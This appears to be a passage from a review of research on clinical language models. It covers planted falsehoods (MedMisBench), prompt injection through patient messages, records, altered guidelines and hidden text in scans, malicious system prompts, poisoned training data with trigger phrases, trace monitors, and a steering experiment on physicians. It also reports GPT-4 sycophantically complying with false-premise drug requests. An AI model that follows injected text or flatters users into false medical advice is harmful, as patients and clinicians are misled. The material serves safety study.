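The warning prompt prevented a third of the failures on average and more than half of GPT-4o's. Similar warnings in *Cancer-Myth* and CPB-Bench also led models to challenge patients who had said nothing wrong, so a hospital would need to test the prompt on unaltered cases before relying on it.

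### False advice in hospital notes

In a larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026, Omar, Sorin and colleagues planted false advice instead of invented entities. The study covered 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts, according to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, a detailed summary of the study. Two physicians added one fabricated recommendation to each of a set of real hospital discharge notes. The researchers also used 140 false health claims from public forums and a set of simulated vignettes.

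One altered note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms. Several models accepted this advice, according to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the researchers' institution. (The release counts nine leading models and over a million prompts, so it may describe only part of the study.)

With neutral wording, models accepted the false content in nearly a third of all prompts and nearly half of those containing discharge notes. Acceptance was much lower for social media claims and low for the vignettes. All of these prompts asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information. A clinician who asks for a summary of a discharge note doesn't give the model that hint, so acceptance in routine use could be higher.

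Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributed the gap between notes and social media to apparent authority. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two collections contain different claims. Forum posts about putting garlic in the rectum repeat common rumours, and the models' training data probably included text debunking them. Physicians wrote the discharge advice for the study, and some of it was subtle, such as avoiding citrus fruit before laboratory tests. Formal medical language also cannot fully explain the gap, because physicians wrote the vignettes too, and few models accepted the false claims in those.

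For a better test of authority, the researchers framed each of the same claims using ten logical fallacies. An appeal to popularity, roughly "everyone says so", cut acceptance to about one prompt in eight, perhaps because models have learned to associate such phrases with rumours. Appeals to authority and slippery-slope arguments increased acceptance overall. Neither made a material difference for the social media claims alone, so an authoritative tone does not make models materially more likely to accept a claim they already recognise as false.

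Larger models generally accepted fewer of the falsehoods. Those with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. One model accepted very few only because it declined to give its answers in the required format, so its low rate does not indicate whether it recognised the false claims.

### How MedMisBench works

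Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *MedMisBench*, built a much larger test in which the planted falsehood always supports a particular wrong answer. They started with 25,726 questions from five collections. Four are medical, and the other is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard academic questions from which they took the text-only medical ones. They then worked in four steps:

1. A language model checked whether one of five kinds of falsehood could be applied naturally to every wrong option while the right answer stayed right. It rejected the question when uncertain, and 10,932 questions remained.
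2. The researchers randomly gave each question one of three apparent sources. The sentence could have no stated source, come from the patient, or come from an authority such as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital protocol.
3. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one sentence for each answer option. The sentence for the right option was true, and each of the others was a falsehood supporting its own wrong option. This produced 48,889 false sentences.
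4. Each tested model answered the original question, the question with one false sentence added, and the question with the full set of sentences added.

The five kinds of false content are easiest to understand from the researchers' examples:

- Reversing a relationship or sequence. A supposed sepsis protocol requires an antibiotic before the imaging that would confirm the diagnosis.
- Corrupting a threshold. The text says that doctors should give metoprolol after a heart attack whenever systolic blood pressure stays above 90.
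- Reinterpreting a real clue. A supposed hospital protocol treats fever, flank pain and blood in the urine as a kidney infection.
- Adding a spurious anchor, a striking but irrelevant detail. A patient had a blister on the eyelid recently and is convinced that the eye problem is herpes.
- Inventing an exception. A father says that the mother's recent whooping cough vaccine means the family does not need preventive antibiotics.

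The main measure is the attack success rate, which in MedMisBench is the share of questions a model first answered correctly but got wrong once the text was added. The sentences in MedMisBench were not chosen for having fooled a model, unlike those in MedFuzz and the parrot sentence in *EXCISE*.

### One false sentence or a full set

Zhou and colleagues tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of eleven configurations. Average accuracy was 71.1% on the original questions, 38.0% with one false sentence, and 70.5% with the full set. The table gives each model's results, at the higher effort level where there were two.

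| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, one false sentence | Accuracy, full set | Attack success, one false sentence | Attack success, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.5% | 29.9% | 82.1% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | 53.0% | 85.0% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77.6% | 37.2% | 70.4% | 54.0% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 47.5% | 81.6% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
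| Gemma 4 26B | 68.6% | 30.6% | 59.0% | 59.4% | 31.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.7% | 22.2% | 36.7% | 65.1% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47.0% | 27.1% | 49.5% | 65.1% | 41.1% |

These models date from 2026 or slightly earlier, and their makers have since replaced several of them with newer ones. The ranking is still informative because it does not follow ordinary accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly before the falsehood was planted, but got almost two-thirds of those wrong after a single false sentence was added.

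When models abandoned a correct answer, they usually switched to the wrong option that the false sentence supported. This happened in 45.4% of the questions they had first answered correctly. In a further 6.1%, they switched to a different wrong option, so general confusion explains only a small part of the new errors.

The full set contains a true statement supporting the right answer, so it helps models that didn't know the answer while misleading some that did. The 70.5% with the full set therefore does not mean that models ignored the falsehoods. GPT-5.4's results show both effects. It lost 4.2% of its correct answers, about 3.4 points of accuracy, yet its overall accuracy rose by 3.7 points, so it must have gained about 7 points on questions it had first got wrong. MedGemma, a model Google trained for medicine, lost more than half of its correct answers even when given the true statement.

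More reasoning did not reliably help. Raising the reasoning effort reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 from 39.6% to 36.1%, but increased it against Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%, even though Flash-Lite became more accurate on the original questions. A model that reasons for longer may spend some of that effort working out the consequences of the false sentence.

The apparent source mattered most. Sentences attributed to an authority succeeded 69.5% of the time on average, those without a source 65.2%, and those attributed to the patient only 18.5%. Among the kinds of content, invented exceptions (64.1%) and corrupted thresholds (60.9%), which give the model a false rule for deciding, succeeded most often. Spurious anchors, which only give it another detail to consider, succeeded least often (20.9%).

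The low rate for patients is reassuring when a patient wrongly denies a penicillin allergy, but a patient may also be the only person who knows about an allergy that the chart omits. MedMisBench never tests a true statement from a patient by itself, so its scores cannot show whether a model weighs what patients say or dismisses it.

### Was the original answer still correct?

Zhou and colleagues recruited 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers from seven countries to check that the added sentences had not changed the correct answers. The panel reviewed 89 questions, and at least two people rated 64 of them.

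Reviewers judged that the original answer was preserved in 75 of the 89 questions (84.3%). They rated the added sentence clinically plausible in 72 (80.9%) and clearly false in 65 (73.0%). In the other 24, it was less clearly false, including three where it was potentially true. A sentence that cites a local protocol is particularly hard to judge, since hospitals do have their own rules and their doctors may have to follow them.

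The main result holds despite these flaws. Even if the correct answer had changed in 15.7% of all the questions, and models had been marked as failing every one of those for correctly changing their answers, the average attack success rate on the remaining questions would still be about 42%, compared with the published 51.5%. The flaws could matter more for comparisons between models, because a model that correctly changes its answer on a faulty question gets a worse score than one that does not.

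No reviewer checked the questions from MedJourney, a Chinese collection that supplies a fifth of the benchmark, because some of the panel could not read Chinese. The only check on those questions was the language model's filtering.

The same panel also judged the harm that could follow from 89 responses by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. In 34 of them (38.2%), the answer was wrong, the model had relied on the falsehood, and the possible harm was serious. This is not the rate across the benchmark, because failures appear to be over-represented in the sample. At least 75 of the reviewed answers (84%) were wrong, whereas the three models gave wrong answers to between 47% and 70% of all questions with one false sentence. The 38.2% figure also uses the more cautious judgment when two reviewers disagreed, and would fall to 20.2% if both had to agree.

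When a question contained a clearly false sentence, 44.6% of responses fell into the most serious group, compared with 23.8% when the sentence was less clearly false. The harm was therefore not an artefact of debatable sentences.

### When every added sentence is false

In the single-sentence test, the added text is always wrong, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring it and answering the original question. But a model that ignored everything except the question would be useless for reading a medical record. Most statements in guidelines and discharge notes are presumably true, and a clinician who gives a model such a statement usually wants the model to use it. The test therefore penalises reliance on supplied text, which serves clinicians well most of the time.

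The full set only partly solves the problem. It includes a true sentence, but always alongside several false ones, and few real records contain a separate argument for every possible diagnosis.

Zhou and colleagues tried a prompt warning models that the added context might be false, outdated, irrelevant or misleading. On a subset of 600 questions, it lowered the attack success rate by 10 to 14 points in three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed 48.3% of the time. Its accuracy on the original questions also fell from 85.3% to 81.5%, though the other two models' accuracy changed little. The warning was correct every time in the single-sentence test, but it would not always be correct in a clinic.

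Letting a model search the web is a more promising remedy because the model can then check the claim. On the 93 HLE questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro abandoned about 22 of its 27 correct answers after reading the false sentence when it could not search, and about 5 of 31 when it could. Flash-Lite improved less, from about 18 of 23 to 11 of 27. The numbers are small, and a search can only check general medical claims, not facts about a particular patient, such as a penicillin allergy.

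In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared the effects of false and true context by adding a single false or true sentence to 8,627 MedMisBench questions. They tested GPT-5.4 and two downloadable models, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and a small 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

When the sentence was true, every model chose the option the sentence supported more than 88% of the time. When the sentence was false evidence, GPT-5.4 chose the supported option 21% of the time, gpt-oss-120b 43% and the small DeepSeek model 63%. Part of the gap arises because the models already favoured the right option before reading the sentence, but GPT-5.4 clearly did not just follow whatever it read. The small DeepSeek model was much less selective. A test that used only false sentences could not have distinguished a model that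 follows every sentence from one that follows mainly the true ones.

### A bare assertion works better than evidence

Linzmayer and Elhadad also compared two kinds of false added sentence. One was MedMisBench's fabricated medical claim, and the other asserted that a particular option was correct without giving a reason. The bare assertion was more effective at misleading all three models.

| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Responses that did not mention the evidence | Responses that did not mention the assertion |
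|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (14B) | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The last two columns come from a subset of 1,153 questions in which the sentence had no stated source. Most responses to a bare assertion did not mention it, and in 61% to 88% of those responses the model had adopted the asserted answer, which is a problem for any clinician who reads it. When responses did not mention fabricated evidence, the model had adopted the false option in only 2% to 15% of them.

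A clinician can't apply this rule in practice, because interpreting the silence requires knowing which kind of falsehood the model has read.

The source of the assertion again made a large difference. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 71 points more often when the assertion came from an authority, 53 points more often when it had no source, and only 4 points more often when it came from the patient.

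The reasoning traces that the two open models wrote before answering were more revealing, leaving out the added sentence in only 2% to 19% of cases. OpenAI withholds GPT-5.4's trace.

Linzmayer and Elhadad studied how a false sentence can influence a reasoning trace that never mentions it, using 40 such traces from the small DeepSeek model. They cut each trace at regular points, attached the first part to the same question without the false sentence, and had the model finish its answer 30 times. Any remaining bias towards the wrong answer had to come from the reasoning already written. The wrong answer became the more likely one about a third of the way through the typical trace with fabricated evidence, and almost three-quarters of the way through with a bare assertion.

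This may mean that false evidence distorts the reasoning early, while a bare assertion influences the conclusion after fairly normal reasoning. However, the researchers had no matching traces without a false sentence, and models may commit to an answer late even without one. Forty traces from one small model are also too few to show how frontier models behave.

The researchers tested whether a second program could catch the corrupted answers. GPT-4.1 mini read either the trace or the response and estimated how likely it was that something outside the clinical evidence had influenced the decision. At a threshold where it wrongly flagged 5% of clean answers, it caught 46% of gpt-oss-120b's corrupted decisions from the traces, and 78% after the researchers described what corrupted reasoning looks like. From responses alone, it caught no more than 32% for any model.

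The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers tested the description on the same data they used to write it. The monitor also read a clean copy of the case, which made unsupported claims easier to spot. A hospital would often have only the contaminated record. Still, the gap between traces and responses gives hospitals a reason to ask, before they buy access to a model, whether they can see its reasoning.

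### Requests that rest on a false premise

A tester can also build a falsehood into a task. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models would comply with illogical requests about drugs that required them to produce false medical information. In the penicillin example, the equivalent would be asking for a leaflet that recommends amoxicillin to people allergic to penicillin. A model that knows amoxicillin is a penicillin has enough information to refuse.

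GPT-4 consistently complied with such requests, according to *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts*, an announcement from the researchers' hospital network, Mass General Brigham. The researchers attributed this to sycophancy, a tendency to be excessively agreeable. Targeted training improved the models' responses.

This failure differs from accepting a fake laboratory test as real. GPT-4 had the relevant knowledge but did not use it to challenge the request, so giving it more medical facts would probably not have helped. The request could come from a confused pharmacist or from someone who wants to spread false advice, and a good model should correct the premise in either case.

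MedMisBench and the reasoning study each used a single exchange, but a patient can repeat a false belief after the model has rejected it. Manczak and colleagues began to measure this in *Shallow robustness, deep vulnerabilities* (2025), a multi-turn evaluation of medical models. Based on earlier research on persuasion, Linzmayer and Elhadad expect that fabricated evidence may work better than bare assertion in a longer conversation. If so, the ranking in their results may not hold for a chatbot that talks to patients.

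### Error, attack or neither?

Researchers have not settled on a name for these tests. Omar and colleagues called their test an attack in 2025 but wrote about susceptibility to misinformation in 2026. Zhou and colleagues use "misleading medical context" in their title but define the ability they measure as keeping a correct judgment "under adversarial context".

One view is that it hardly matters whether a falsehood was planted or accidental, because the model receives only the text. Announcing their 2025 results in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation*, Omar and colleagues said that false details misled chatbots whether the errors were intentional or accidental. Linzmayer and Elhadad describe how an accidental error can arise: a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis, colleagues copy it from one progress note to the next, and eventually it reads like confirmed history.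 A tester who writes the same diagnosis into a note creates the same problem for the model, so the same safeguard should work in both cases.

This argument is strongest when the planted text closely matches something from a real record, and most planted text does not. MedMisBench puts its false sentence directly after the answer options and aims it at one of them. Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that this arrangement is cleaner than the errors in real records. It is also unclear whether accidental and deliberate falsehoods make models fail for the same reasons. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) examines this question for language models in general.

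The opposing view is that the tester's choices change what a failure rate means, even if every sentence is realistic. Zhou and colleagues kept only 42.5% of their original questions, and only 24.5% of those from MedQA, because the falsehood had to fit every wrong option. Every question they kept was given a false sentence that supported a specific mistake. Nobody knows how often real records contain a falsehood so relevant to the decision.

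If one record in 100 contained a plausible falsehood and a model followed half of those falsehoods, it would make this kind of error in 0.5% of records. MedMisBench estimates only how often a model follows a falsehood, and only for sentences like those in its own tests. A hospital would need to audit its records to find out how often they contain falsehoods.

Developers have no reason to dismiss these results as attacks, because explaining and fixing a failure depends on the text of the input. But a failure rate can't be turned into an estimate of risk without accounting for how the inputs were selected, so a hospital should not read 51.5% as the chance that a model will mislead its doctors. "Planted falsehood" is a better name than either label because it describes what the tester did without implying that a real attacker exists or that the error is common.

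Deliberate influence doesn't always involve a falsehood. A drug company might pay for a clearly labelled advert to appear beside the material a model reads before recommending a treatment. The advert is deliberate, so it isn't a documentation error. "Attack" seems wrong too, because the advert hides nothing and may contain only true statements. It resembles the accurate but selectively chosen billing codes in Finlayson and colleagues' article.

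An advertised drug may be a good choice for the patient, so a tester could not count every recommendation of it as a failure. It would be more useful to measure how much more often the model recommends the drug for the same case with the advert than without it.

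## What happens when someone attacks a clinical model on purpose?

In laboratory tests, attackers often get clinical models to give the answer they want. In the main studies of 2025 and 2026, average success rates ranged from about 20% to nearly 100%, and most doctors misled by a manipulated model noticed nothing unusual. However, there are no known attacks on clinical language models in routine use.

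How much an attack matters depends on whether the attacker must control the user's message, a document or tool the model reads, the hidden instructions a developer gives the model, or its training data. Prompt injection means inserting instructions or false material into anything the model reads to redirect its output. Data poisoning means corrupting the training data, which changes the model itself.

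### The user's message

In the simplest case, the attacker is the user. A patient who wants oxycodone could paste invented research into a chatbot along with the request. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an intruder asking a poorly secured hospital system for a list of patients with HIV. Someone else could also add text to a patient's message on its way to the model, for instance through a malicious browser extension, and the patient would never see it.

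Lee and colleagues tested this kind of tampering in a study published in *JAMA Network Open* in December 2025. They simulated conversations between a patient and a chatbot in 12 scenarios, using three small commercial models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. In the attacked conversations, a program added text to the patient's request for treatment. Some of this text used the patient's own details to promote a product, while in most of the gravest scenarios it cited invented research or guidelines.

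The models made the unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 attacked conversations (94.4%) and in 4 of 108 without an attack. Under attack, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini failed every time, and Claude 3 Haiku failed 30 times out of 36. The researchers ran each scenario three times on each model, so the 108 attacked conversations cover only 36 combinations of model and scenario.

The article reports that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 trials of extreme harm, such as recommending thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman. But it lists five scenarios in that category, which would make 45 trials. The figure was probably swapped with the 42 of 45 given for the next category down, high harm, though the success rate is above 90% either way. Claude 3 Haiku's six refusals fit this explanation, since three concerned thalidomide and three concerned oxycodone for a cough, which the researchers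 classed as high harm.

A supplement seller could profit from some of these attacks, since five of the scenarios promoted red ginseng alone. It is harder to see who would benefit from giving thalidomide to pregnant women, apart from someone who wants to cause harm or discredit the chatbot.

The unsafe advice was still present at the end of 75 of the 108 conversations. Half of the attacked opioid conversations ended with an inappropriate recommendation, but so did 10 of the 36 opioid conversations without an attack, which means the attack was not the only cause.

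In October 2025, Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario on three larger models, this time inserting the hidden text at the start of the conversation. The attack worked in all five runs on GPT-5, all five on Gemini 2.5 Pro and four of five on Claude Sonnet 4.5. This shows that the leading models of that time were vulnerable, but 15 runs of one scenario can't give a general failure rate.

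### Records and retrieved documents

An attacker who cannot alter the user's message may still be able to add to the other text the model reads. A hospital employee can write in the patient's record, an outside clinic can send a letter, and a company can publish a document that a search tool later retrieves. The attacker's likely aims range from selling a drug to extortion.

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, tested what happens once such text is in a model's input. To the end of each of 591 exam questions about patients, they added a passage arguing for a randomly chosen wrong answer. An attack succeeded if the model had first answered correctly and then switched to that wrong answer. Averaged over eight kinds of passage, this happened in 28.7% of cases for Qwen3.8-27B and 52.2% for the older Llama-3.3-70B.

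The researchers also tested systems in which several copies of a model play different clinicians and discuss the case. All the simulated clinicians read the same contaminated record. In one such system, the attack succeeded in 26.8% of cases with Qwen and 60.9% with Llama. Discussion hardly helped one model and left the other worse off. With Llama, most of the group agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of the records without an attack and almost two-thirds of those with one.

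Existing defences stopped most passages containing commands to the model but were less effective against those that looked like clinical opinion. A note attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists contains no command for a filter to detect, and it succeeded in 31% of cases with Qwen and 44% with Llama even with the best available defence against it.

The models could usually recognise the bad passage when asked about it separately. When a system had followed a passage, the researchers asked the same model whether the patient's symptoms and test results supported it, and the model rejected it 84% to 89% of the time. They used this to build a defence that separates findings from clinical judgments, removes any judgment the findings do not support, and asks the system to decide again. The defence cut the attacks' success rates to between 3.7% and 7.4%, with almost no loss of accuracy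 on clean cases.

Sakib and colleagues report that the defence also held up against attackers who knew how it worked. However, forged findings are in principle harder to defend against than forged opinions, because the defence relies on findings as evidence. It can check a forged opinion such as "The specialist team recommends amoxicillin" against a penicillin allergy elsewhere in the record, but a forged finding such as "No penicillin allergy" looks like evidence itself.

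In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) compared attacks in the user's message with attacks in retrieved documents. They tested 13 models, including versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and MedGemma, on a benchmark of 9,697 items, 1,226 of which are attacks. They rated harm from 0 to 4 and reported separate rates for answers that reached level 2 and those that reached level 3, the threshold for serious harm. Attacks in retrieved documents produced a larger share of moderate failures than attacks in the user's message. Defences that reduced the total number of failures did not always reduce the serious ones, so a hospital comparing defences needs both figures.

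Their main rates are probably too high. A language model did the scoring, and the software could not read 27% of its verdicts on the attacks. The researchers counted all of those as unsafe, which is cautious but adds failures that nobody observed. An appendix gives the results without the unreadable verdicts.

Like MedMisBench, both studies start with the harmful text already in place, so neither estimates how often an attacker could get it there.

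### Altered guidelines

Many clinical systems look up guidelines before answering, partly to stop the model from inventing things. The lookup protects patients only if the guideline is genuine. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 500 emergency and hospital vignettes, each with an authentic guideline excerpt and a version containing a single harmful or misleading change, such as a deleted allergy warning or a wrong dose. The excerpts were labeled "Tool A" and "Tool B", and the model had to choose the more trustworthy one.

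The models chose the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. They may often have been guessing rather than deceived, since a model that noticed no difference would choose the altered version half the time. If the models either spotted the change or guessed, they spotted it in only about 19% of decisions. Their explanations support this reading, because in two-thirds of the wrong choices they described the two excerpts as equivalent.

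The order of the excerpts affected the models' choices more than the content did. The models chose the first excerpt 72.7% of the time. They chose the altered version in 63.3% of decisions when it came first and 17.7% when it came second. An attacker would therefore gain a lot from pushing a false guideline to the top of the search results, perhaps more than from making the forgery subtle.

Accuracy ranged from 44% for Mixtral-8x7B, an old open model, to 78.2% for DeepSeek Reasoner. Omar and colleagues report that models did worst on the changes most dangerous to patients, such as missing drug warnings. The breakdown behind that claim is unreliable because its counts total 12,002 decisions rather than 10,500.

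The test was simpler than a working system. The models did not search for sources; they saw two excerpts and had to pick one, whereas a real system could retrieve several sources or ask for help. A hospital could also accidentally create much the same problem as the altered guideline by forgetting to remove an old protocol, although the models were fairly good at rejecting versions marked as outdated.

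### Images with hidden text

Models that read scans will also read any words in them. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) made 594 attempts to get four models to report that nothing was wrong in images of confirmed cancers. They used 18 images, including scans, skin photographs and tissue slides, and put the instruction in the accompanying text, in the image itself or in an earlier image. Some of the writing in the images was too faint or too small for a person to notice easily.

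| Model | Cancers missed without an attack | Cancers missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Hiding the text by making it faint worked about as well as writing it obviously against GPT-4o and Reka Core. Claude 3 Opus, however, missed 14% of cancers when the text was faint and 69% when it was obvious, probably because it had not read the faint text. Having a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the answer failed to protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. An instruction to behave ethically did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which then missed 27.8% of cancers under attack instead of 64.8%.

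Clusmann and colleagues name criminals, blackmailers, malicious insiders and states engaged in cyberwarfare as possible attackers. Scans are a plausible route for an attack because many come from outside the hospital, sometimes on a disc that a patient brings from another clinic.

Every image in that study showed a cancer, so it did not test whether hidden text can also make a model report disease that isn't there. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* by Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), a follow-up on surgical video, tested whether false captions could make models miss bleeding or report bleeding that wasn't there. Captions that contradicted the video cut Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 100% to 77% on clips with bleeding and from 90% to 67% on clips without it. Qwen 2.5-VL was correct on only 3% of the clips without bleeding when the caption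 falsely reported it.

Across 100 clips and eight kinds of task, attacks in the text prompt lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most resistant of the four models, from 80% to 45%. Captions lasting the whole clip did far more damage than brief ones. Surgeons might notice a caption that stays on screen that long, but one of the disguised captions, made to look like ordinary device information, misled OpenAI's o4-mini as badly as the conspicuous version.

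### Hidden instructions

Companies that build a medical chatbot on someone else's model usually give the model standing instructions that users cannot see. Whoever writes these instructions has more power over the model than any outsider, because the model is supposed to follow them. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues suggest that drug companies and health care providers might exploit this power for their own interests.

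The researchers drew 1,200 patient notes from an American intensive care database and set aside the last 200 for testing. Several models gave advice on vaccination, medication and diagnostic tests, with and without malicious instructions. The researchers also retrained models on the other 1,000 notes, using either normal answers or the harmful answers that the malicious instructions had produced. These are the results for GPT-4o.

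| Share of patients for whom GPT-4o recommended | Normal | Malicious instructions | Retrained on normal answers | Retrained on harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| A dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| An MRI scan | 29.9% | 93.5% | 45.5% | 97.0% |

It is debatable whether the results with malicious instructions show a lack of robustness. Following the operator's instructions is what makes a model useful, and here the operator is the attacker. A model that recommends extra scans on request may simply be obeying, but a good medical model should refuse to recommend a dangerous drug combination, whoever asks.

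The vaccine results also depend on how often each model recommended the vaccine before any attack. Llama-2 70B recommended it to only 8% of patients, which left little for the malicious instructions to change.

Rewording the malicious instructions before they reached GPT-4o lowered the attack success rate by an average of 33 percentage points. A hospital could reword the instructions only if it could see them. Yang and colleagues recommend a simpler remedy, which is to make all the instructions visible to users. A doctor or regulator could then read what the company had told the model to do.

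### Training data

An attacker can also corrupt the model before a hospital uses it. Anyone can retrain an open model and put the altered copy online, and a hospital that wants to keep patient data on its own computers may well download one. In a study by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4o models retrained on harmful answers scored about the same on standard medical exams as those retrained on normal answers. On MedQA, the harmful versions scored 79% to 81% and the normal ones 80% to 82%.

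Standard exams missed the problem, but a test on the hospital's own tasks would have found it easily, because the vaccine recommendations fell by almost 80 points. A careful attacker would make the model misbehave only when a secret phrase appears. Goh and colleagues cite research in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a model's answers to prompts containing such a phrase. They also cite research from Anthropic in which such hidden behaviour survived the usual safety training.

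Yang and colleagues found one possible sign of tampering. Retraining on harmful answers changed the model's internal numbers more than retraining on normal answers did. This sign is hard to use in practice because a hospital with a single downloaded model has nothing to compare it with.

Poisoning the original training data requires no access to the finished model. Developers collect much of that data from the web, where anybody can publish. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from an American health agency, describes how Alber and colleagues simulated such an attack by planting false medical information in a popular training dataset. Goh and colleagues report that when false information made up 0.001% of the training text, the resulting model was more likely to produce harmful medical statements. They add that poisoned models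 do about as well as clean ones on the usual tests.

That is one word fragment in 100,000, so an attack on a dataset of a trillion fragments would need ten million false ones, and all of them would have to get past the developer's filtering. The most plausible attackers are probably organisations that already publish on a large scale, such as a company promoting a product or a group campaigning against a vaccine.

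The web also contains many false medical claims from people who believe them. Eric Oermann, the neurosurgeon whose team did the work, told NYU Langone that language models rely heavily on unverified training data, which makes them vulnerable to inaccurate information. A model trained on sincere errors could give the same bad advice as one poisoned on purpose.

### Would a doctor notice?

Hospitals usually plan for a clinician to review what the model recommends. Goh and colleagues call human review the most critical layer of their proposed defences, and Clusmann and colleagues also recommend it. Both proposals depend on the clinician being able to recognise bad advice.

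Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, a randomised experiment with 225 physicians from 42 countries. All worked in neurocritical care, the intensive care of patients with brain injuries and similar conditions, and made decisions about anonymised cases from that field. Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. In one condition, the model had secret instructions to steer them towards choices that an expert panel had judged harmful, and in the other it had instructions to steer them towards the correct ones.

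Physicians made the harmful choice at 49% of the targeted decisions with the manipulated model and 2% with the aligned one. Correct choices fell from 83% to 25%. Of the 225 physicians, 190 made at least one harmful decision with the manipulated model, compared with 21 with the aligned one. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected.

Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering. Of the 190 who made harmful decisions with the manipulated model, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 noticed something odd but still made at least one harmful decision, so a vague sense that the software is behaving strangely is not enough to prevent harm.

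These physicians were specialists in their own field, so a general doctor or a patient would probably do no better. There are two reasons not to treat 49% as the rate to expect in a hospital. First, a wrong decision in the experiment could not hurt anyone, and doctors may check more carefully with a real patient, although they may also have less time. Second, the experiment compared harmful help with good help, so it does not show how the same physicians would have decided alone. Some of the fall in correct choices may come from losing a useful assistant.

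The experiment is closest to an attack through hidden instructions, in which the attacker shapes everything the model tells the doctor. One false sentence in a record gives the attacker much less control, and a doctor who knows the patient might catch it. But the result is strong enough that a hospital should not count a doctor's approval as an independent safeguard when the doctor's information comes from the model.

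Human approval is more useful when the reviewer has another source to check against. A pharmacist has a good chance of stopping a prescription for amoxicillin if it appears beside an allergy record that the model cannot edit. A doctor who must approve every change to a medication list can reject one that nobody asked for. The physicians in the experiment had a harder task, because the model that proposed the harmful choice could also produce arguments for it.

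### Has anyone attacked a model in use?

All the attacks described above are experiments. Goh and colleagues promise real-life examples in their October 2026 overview, but they give only demonstrations by researchers and hypothetical prompts. They do not name an attack on a clinical language model that a hospital or patients were using.

This absence is some evidence against widespread crude attacks. If many chatbots were recommending thalidomide to pregnant women, somebody would probably have noticed and traced the cause. The absence also fits what we know about attackers' motives. Zhang and colleagues note that ransomware and similar attacks compromise millions of patient records each year. A criminal who has broken into a hospital network can make money more directly by demanding a ransom for its data than by changing a model's output about a scan. Dishonest doctors can still use upcoding,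 which is easier than attacking a model.

The absence of reports is much weaker evidence about subtle attacks, because people cannot report what they do not notice. In the steering experiment, 190 physicians made harmful decisions and two suspected manipulation. A doctor who did notice a bad recommendation would probably blame an ordinary model error, especially if the cause was a forged note that looked like any other. Poisoned training data would be even harder to identify, since Goh and colleagues expect the resulting incidents to leave no obvious trace of the tampering.

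Hospitals could improve this evidence by keeping a copy of everything the model read before each recommendation, including its hidden instructions. If a recommendation was harmful, investigators could then check the copy for inserted text. Without these records, they may be unable to tell an attack from a copying error, and a low number of reported attacks will remain hard to interpret.

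## Does a result on one kind of test predict the other?

A result on one kind of test only partly predicts a result on the other. Poor results on misleading inputs predict some weakness under attack, because an attacker who tries enough ordinary inputs will find ones the model gets wrong. Weakness under attack predicts poor results on misleading inputs much less reliably, and models that rank high on one kind of test often rank low on the other. No published study seems to have tested the question properly on clinical models.

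### Averages and worst cases

The standard definitions of corruption robustness and adversarial robustness come from image recognition. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defined corruption robustness as a classifier's average accuracy on common defects such as blur, fog and compression, weighted by how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is accuracy under the worst small change that someone can find for that classifier.

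These definitions carry over to clinical text almost unchanged, except that nobody knows the weights, because hospitals have audited only some kinds of error.

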